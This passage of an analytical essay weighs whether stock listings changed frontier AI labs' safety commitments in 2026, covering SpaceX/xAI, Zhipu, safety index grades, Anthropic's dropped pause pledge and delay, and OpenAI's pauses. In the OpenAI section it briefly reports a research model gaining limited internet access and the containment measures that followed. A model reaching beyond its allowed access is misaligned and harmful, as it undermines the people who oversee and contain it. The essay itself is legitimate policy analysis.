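Musk's control of SpaceX is simpler than the arrangement at Anthropic, and no trust or foundation can object if he wants to release a model. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class A shares with one vote each, which the public bought, and Class B shares with ten. Class B would outvote Class A if it made up just over an eleventh of all the shares. Class B holders alone also elect a majority of the board. Musk therefore chooses most of the directors for as long as he holds most of the Class B votes, even if he sells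 enough stock to lose his overall voting majority.

The listing did make SpaceX describe some of the risks from Grok, xAI's chatbot. SpaceX warned in a draft filing that it could lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexually abusive images made with xAI's tools, according to The Jerusalem Post, which cited Reuters' review of the draft in April. The company also warned about Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes, which it designed to be "more candid, direct, or less reserved" (PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*). It had set aside $530 million for possible legal losses, partly because of complaints about sexualised images, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*.

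That sum is about 0.02% of SpaceX's $2.5 trillion stock market value in June. Losing access to a large market would cost far more, but a company that has warned investors about a risky feature can legally keep selling it.

SOC Investment Group complained that SpaceX's IPO filing left out a March post in which Musk wrote that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up" after staff departures, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. The group asked whether SpaceX should have considered writing down xAI's value. Departures on that scale could also harm safety work, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

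There is little evidence on what has changed since the listing. SpaceX released Grok 4.5 within weeks (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*), but OpenAI, which was not listed, released GPT-5.6 in the same month. The institute lowered xAI's grade from D to F in July, but it had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before SpaceX shares began trading. The lower grade therefore reflects xAI's conduct under private ownership. Preparing for the IPO might have distracted the company from safety, but so might the merger and the loss of staff.

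### Zhipu and MiniMax

The Chinese labs Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong a day apart in January 2026. Both had already signed the Seoul AI safety commitments, Zhipu in May 2024 and MiniMax later. Signatories promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. They were supposed to publish frameworks explaining this by February 2025, but neither Zhipu nor MiniMax met the deadline.

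Zhipu had still not published a framework when the Future of Life Institute assessed it five months after the listing. The reviewers found it more transparent than other Chinese labs, with some safety research built into its products and a system for responding to incidents. But they thought its rating reflected Chinese regulation more than its own initiative, and called its deference to the government on extreme risks "complete passivity".

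Zhipu's grade from the institute fell from D in the last edition before its listing to D- in the first edition after it. DeepSeek, a private Chinese lab, fell further over the same period, from D to F, so the listing probably doesn't explain Zhipu's decline. The institute doesn't rate MiniMax, so no similar comparison is possible for it.

### Listed and private labs compared

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. For its summer 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine developers on evidence covering 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their scores. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) covered the previous edition in December 2025, before any of the 2026 listings.

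| Developer | Ownership on 3 June 2026 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Private, listed in November | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Private | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, listed | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Listed | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Listed since January | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Part of Alibaba, listed | D- | D- | 0.87 |
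| xAI | Part of SpaceX, listed later in June | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Private | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Private | Not rated | F | 0.33 |

The four listed developers average 1.27 and the five private ones 1.28, which is nearly the same. If Anthropic and xAI move to the listed group, where they belong today, the listed average rises to 1.40 and the private average falls to 1.03. Listed developers then look better only because the companies have been regrouped, since the calculation includes no change in anyone's safety practices.

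The four listed companies sit together in the middle of the table, but this pattern disappears when Anthropic and xAI change groups. It might mean that listed companies avoid both the best and the worst practices, perhaps because they have large compliance departments and cautious lawyers. It could also be chance. If ownership had nothing to do with the scores, four companies out of nine would still end up next to each other about 5% of the time (6 of 126 possible arrangements), and anyone who looks at nine scores for long enough will find some pattern.

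Changes in the grades are also inconclusive. Among the labs graded twice, grades fell at three of the four private labs and one of the four listed ones. If the four declines were spread at random across these eight labs, at least three would be at private labs about a quarter of the time. OpenAI, one of the private labs whose grade fell, missed a second C+ by only 0.02 points.

The grades partly reflect the institute's own priorities. The indicators include whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, and whether it took part in the institute's survey. The summer edition added indicators for military use and for the handling of serious incidents, so a company's grade could fall even if its conduct didn't change. Microsoft, the most useful example of a listed developer without a controlling founder, isn't in the index.

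The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Some of the companies cited what their competitors were doing. Two of the four were private at the time, so a lab can retreat from a safety commitment even without public shareholders.

Newer ratings assess models instead of companies. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) measures how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports on a test of how models behave as agents, in which models with downloadable weights did worst. Both listed companies such as Alibaba and private ones such as DeepSeek release models with downloadable weights, so a comparison of listed and private companies could easily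 reflect the effect of downloadable weights instead of ownership.

Grades also vary much more within each group than between the two groups. Anthropic and xAI, both private in early June, were two whole grade points apart. Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud both belong to listed companies with profitable older businesses, but their grades differ by more than a point. The labs' founders had different aims, and Musk, for example, built xAI to catch up quickly. Alibaba works under Chinese rules, which require companies to register chatbots with the government but put less emphasis on publishing a safety framework. With nine companies and so many other differences, even a large gap between listed and private labs would be weak evidence that listing had caused it.

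## Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety commitments as listing approached

A comparison of nine labs at one moment gives little evidence about the effects of listing, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's dated decisions can be compared over a year. Anthropic dropped its main safety promise nine months before its IPO, then delayed a training run around the time of the sale. OpenAI stayed private and paused some of its training twice.

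| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| February | Drops its promise to pause training on its own (24 February) | |
| June | Submits a draft prospectus (1 June) | Announces its own confidential filing (8 June) |
| August | | Announces a two-week pause in some training (18 August) |
| September | Amodei calls for an industry slowdown | Altman backs the call. OpenAI stops training its most capable models (20 September) |
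| October | Publishes its prospectus | Resumes training (1 October). Fires three safety researchers (9 October) |
| November | Lists (19 November). Announces a training delay and other limits (30 November) | Describes its new safety case requirement |

### The promise that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each one required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't get the safeguards ready in time. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if they advanced faster than the company's safety procedures. In October 2024, Anthropic added an exception that let it lower its required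 safeguards if a competitor had passed the same threshold without equivalent ones.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed the promise on 24 February 2026. It instead provides for risk reports, outside review, a roadmap of safety goals and recommendations for the whole industry. *TIME* reported that Anthropic would now delay development only if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. They may rarely believe it is ahead when several labs are close together.

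In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) argued that a pause by one developer "could result in a world that is less safe", because the least careful companies would then set the pace. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said the industry had not agreed on the risks as the company had hoped. According to Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement.

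These reasons concern competitors rather than shareholders, but the change leaves Anthropic more exposed to pressure from both. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But a binding promise is useful because the company may later want to break it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some had stopped believing any lab's promises. Anthropic issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May.

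An IPO was already a possibility in February. The *Financial Times* had reported in December 2025 that Anthropic had hired lawyers to prepare for one. A promise to stop training would have been awkward to explain to public investors, but there is no direct evidence that this was a motive. In the same week, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons, at the risk of losing government business.

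### A warning to investors and a protest

In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that it might make decisions that don't favour its short-term results. The warning leaves the company free to delay a model but doesn't require it to.

Critics thought Anthropic was selling shares on a reputation it no longer deserved. On 18 November, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They say it is racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about and has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation".

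The signatories disagree about much else. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants to halt the development of superintelligence, while Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, wants AI to develop faster. Oliver Hart, one of the economists who developed the theory of amoral drift, also signed. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 names by 24 November.

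The statement's claim that Anthropic's pledge is weaker than it was is accurate, but "quietly" is less fair, since the company announced the February change in a public post. A few of those involved have ties to competitors. Igor Babuschkin, who signed, co-founded xAI, and the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised it. The protest had no visible effect on the sale, which Anthropic priced above its advertised range the same day, though most large investors had probably placed their orders by then.

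### What Anthropic did on 30 November

Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, describes the other measures:

- Anthropic won't release new frontier models generally until its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests, improve. Some launches have slipped as a result.
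- It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, including several senior leaders of capabilities research. Dozens had already moved.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at improving future ones.

Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. The delay may be the one Anthropic mentioned in its prospectus. If so, Anthropic chose it as a private lab preparing to list, and disclosed part of it before the public bought any shares. Only the announcement would then be evidence of how a listed lab behaves.

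The six-week delay probably costs Anthropic little compared with the company's value. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $7.8 billion in six weeks. If the next model would raise sales by 25%, the delay would cost about $2 billion in revenue, or roughly 0.1% of the company's $1.65 trillion market value just before the announcement. The cost would be much higher if customers left for good. Losing 2% of its future business would reduce Anthropic's value by about $33 billion.

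The effect on safety may be small too. Anthropic has delayed one training run but hasn't stopped research, so its staff can keep finding better methods with the models they already have. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) cites a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The model suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate.

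The 14-day wait could matter more if Anthropic kept it up. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result isn't independent support for Lifland's estimates. All these figures depend on guesses about how quickly AI will speed up its own development.

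Six extra weeks could still help if Anthropic uses them to secure its model weights, because a thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of its safeguards. The forecasts measure when dangerous capabilities arrive, but not how well prepared the company is. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) points to the transfer of researchers as another real drawback. Another commenter wonders whether Anthropic has just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders would need the company's original schedule to know.

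### What the share price can show

Ortutay reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45%, so Anthropic beat the index by more than 14 percentage points.

| Date | Anthropic's closing price | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | $97.17 | 17% above the IPO price |
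| 25 November | About $82.80 | Down 15% in four trading days |
| 27 November | $91.88 | Up 11% in one day |
| 30 November | $106.45 | Up 15.9% in one day |

The 25 November price is calculated from the next trading day's gain, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). It is consistent with a Reuters report, relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, that the shares had dipped below the $83 IPO price that week. The shares therefore rose 11% on the last trading day before Amodei's announcement.

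Shares in other AI companies also rose on 30 November. Alphabet gained more than 7% after analysts at Jefferies praised a new Gemini model, and two data storage makers rose by over 10%. Associated Press' *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026) describes big AI stocks recovering some of their earlier losses. A week before, these stocks had surged on Monday and fallen back on Tuesday (Choe, 2026, *Drops for Nvidia, Anthropic and other AI stocks drag the U.S. market*).

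To measure investors' reaction to news, economists usually use 100 or more earlier trading days to estimate how closely a share moves with the market. They then subtract the change that the market explains and check whether the remainder is unusually large. Only five daily price changes were available for Anthropic. If its shares normally move three times as much as the Nasdaq, the market explains about 4 points of the rise instead of 1.5, and there isn't yet enough data to tell which figure is more accurate.

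The remainder also has to stand out from ordinary swings. If Anthropic's shares typically move 8% in a day, a delay that cost shareholders 2% of the company's value would be undetectable, and the $2 billion loss estimated above would be far too small to detect. The rise makes it unlikely that investors were horrified, though some may have welcomed Amodei's call to slow Anthropic's competitors.

The delay shows that Anthropic's leaders were willing to announce a small sacrifice to new shareholders, who couldn't have voted them out for it, but not what they would do if a delay cost $200 billion and the shares fell by half. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) links the gap between Anthropic's 14-day wait and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for the industry to investor pressure. Competition could explain the gap just as well,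 because Amodei says American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused training twice when it had no share price to protect. The first pause halted some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules…* (August 2026). The second, more serious pause came after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

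OpenAI then began training its frontier models without live internet access and having its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI now also requires a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that a model is safe enough for a particular use. It reviews each model before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

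A safety case's value depends on the quality of its evidence and of the people who judge it. The AI Futures Project opposes using such cases to set the pace of AI development, and Lifland doubts that risk assessment is advanced enough to avoid disputed judgement calls. Still, the requirement gives OpenAI's safety committee something specific to examine before it decides whether to halt a release.

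OpenAI paused in September while trying to raise up to $30 billion privately, so the need to impress private investors didn't prevent the pause. But its model had just reached the internet, which gave it an obvious reason to stop, and it might have lost customers and investors if it hadn't. Anthropic delayed its training without an incident to prompt it, which required more initiative. OpenAI's pause was shorter but covered evaluation as well as training, so the number of days is a poor measure of which company gave up more.

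Competition had already weakened OpenAI's safety commitments. In April 2025, long before filing for an IPO, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart to Anthropic's policy, saying that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic gave much the same reason for changing its own policy ten months later.

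In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies also wrote that each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, but they didn't mention investors. Most of this pressure would remain if every lab were private, though investors may be one reason companies are so afraid of falling behind.

### Three dismissals

On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found that they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. All three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

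Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was part of his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Both accounts may be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while trying to give an evaluator information it needs, and the rule may be reasonable or too strict. Without the investigation's findings, outsiders can't judge whether the dismissal was fair. The dismissal's effect on other employees may matter more, because employees are often the only people who can tell an evaluator that a test was inadequate.

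Planning for an IPO may have made OpenAI stricter about confidential information, since a company preparing to sell shares has to be careful about what investors learn and when. But private labs also need to keep secrets from competitors, so OpenAI might have fired the researchers even if it had never planned to list.

### Amodei's case for binding every lab

Anthropic began asking for collective limits well before its shares were on sale. In early June, days after the company submitted its draft prospectus, co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro proposed a way for governments and leading developers to slow or pause together (Quartz, 2026). In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for the industry to slow down and conceding that commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom".

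The argument for a law is that a lab that waits alone can lose its lead. Suppose lab A is 30 days ahead of lab B. If only A waits 90 days before using each new model in its research, it could fall up to 60 days behind. If the law makes both wait, A keeps its lead and society gets more time to prepare. Shareholders also couldn't reasonably blame a listed lab's directors for a delay that every competitor had to accept.

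In his November essay, Amodei proposes that Congress require five things:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, test the models.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each lab with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A lab waits, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help build the next.
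5. The government can block the training or deployment of models whose capabilities have outgrown their safeguards.

Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness. He rejects a general pause because he thinks authoritarian countries might then build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible.

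### Too little, or too convenient

Some critics think Amodei is asking for a law instead of doing more himself. Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, agrees that the race is dangerous but argues that the industry can't restrain itself. He points out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". He also objects to Amodei's comparison of invited evaluators with bank regulators, because bank regulators can call on serious government penalties.

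In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) returns to his earlier comparison of AI development to driving at 90 km/h in fog near the Grand Canyon. He had thought Amodei was offering to slow to 50 km/h, but now thinks 85 is closer. Anthropic's 14-day wait is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one Amodei wants for everyone.

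Amodei can reply that a longer wait would let less careful labs take the lead, as Anthropic argued in February. But a lab could use the same argument to excuse almost any retreat, since some competitor will always be less careful. The argument is more convincing from a lab that does as much as it can without falling behind, but Anthropic can best judge how much that is and has the most to gain from a low estimate.

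Others suspect that Amodei wants rules to protect Anthropic's position. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). A trillion-dollar company could afford testing and resident evaluators more easily than a start-up could. The waiting period would instead restrict whoever has the most capable new model and give competitors time to catch up. Which effect was stronger would depend on the details of a bill.

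Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts much of the legislative plan but rejects the strategy behind it. Amodei hopes a leading lab can draw others into a "race to the top" on safety. Mowshowitz replies that the leading lab also draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence, and considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". Lifland supports the first three proposals but would rather pause AI research now and try to negotiate a slowdown with China.

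### Four explanations for the same record

Each change has several possible causes, and more than one may have operated at once.

| Change | Listing | Competition | Politics | A revised view of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Possible, since it was preparing for an IPO | Anthropic's main stated reason | No federal law bound its rivals | It had expected wider agreement on the risks |
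| Anthropic's November measures | Might reassure investors about security | Helps explain why the wait is short | A new Congress sits in January | AI was speeding up AI research |
| OpenAI's September pause | Little sign of it | Gave it a reason not to stop | Little sign of it | A model reached the internet |
| OpenAI's safety cases | Useful evidence of control for future investors | Little sign of it | Might anticipate a law | Followed the same incident |
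| OpenAI's dismissals | Tighter control of information before an IPO | Protecting secrets from rivals | Unclear | Disputed |

Competition is the best explanation for the weaker promises. Anthropic and OpenAI both cited it, and Google DeepMind and Meta retreated from similar pledges even though Meta and DeepMind's parent company were already public. If an approaching IPO were the main cause, Google and Meta would have had no reason to change at the same time. An IPO could still have affected when Anthropic acted or how far it went.

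A changed view of risk fits the November measures better. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI, and Amodei had been calling for a slowdown since September. Politics may also have affected the timing. Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, and a company that expects new laws has good reason to propose its own and show that it can comply with them. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that the six weeks end at about the time the new Congress is seated.

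These measures are the hardest to attribute to the listing, because market pressure alone should have made Anthropic speed up after the IPO. But the company had just completed the largest IPO on record and had not yet published a quarter's results as a listed company, so it may never again find it so easy to be cautious.
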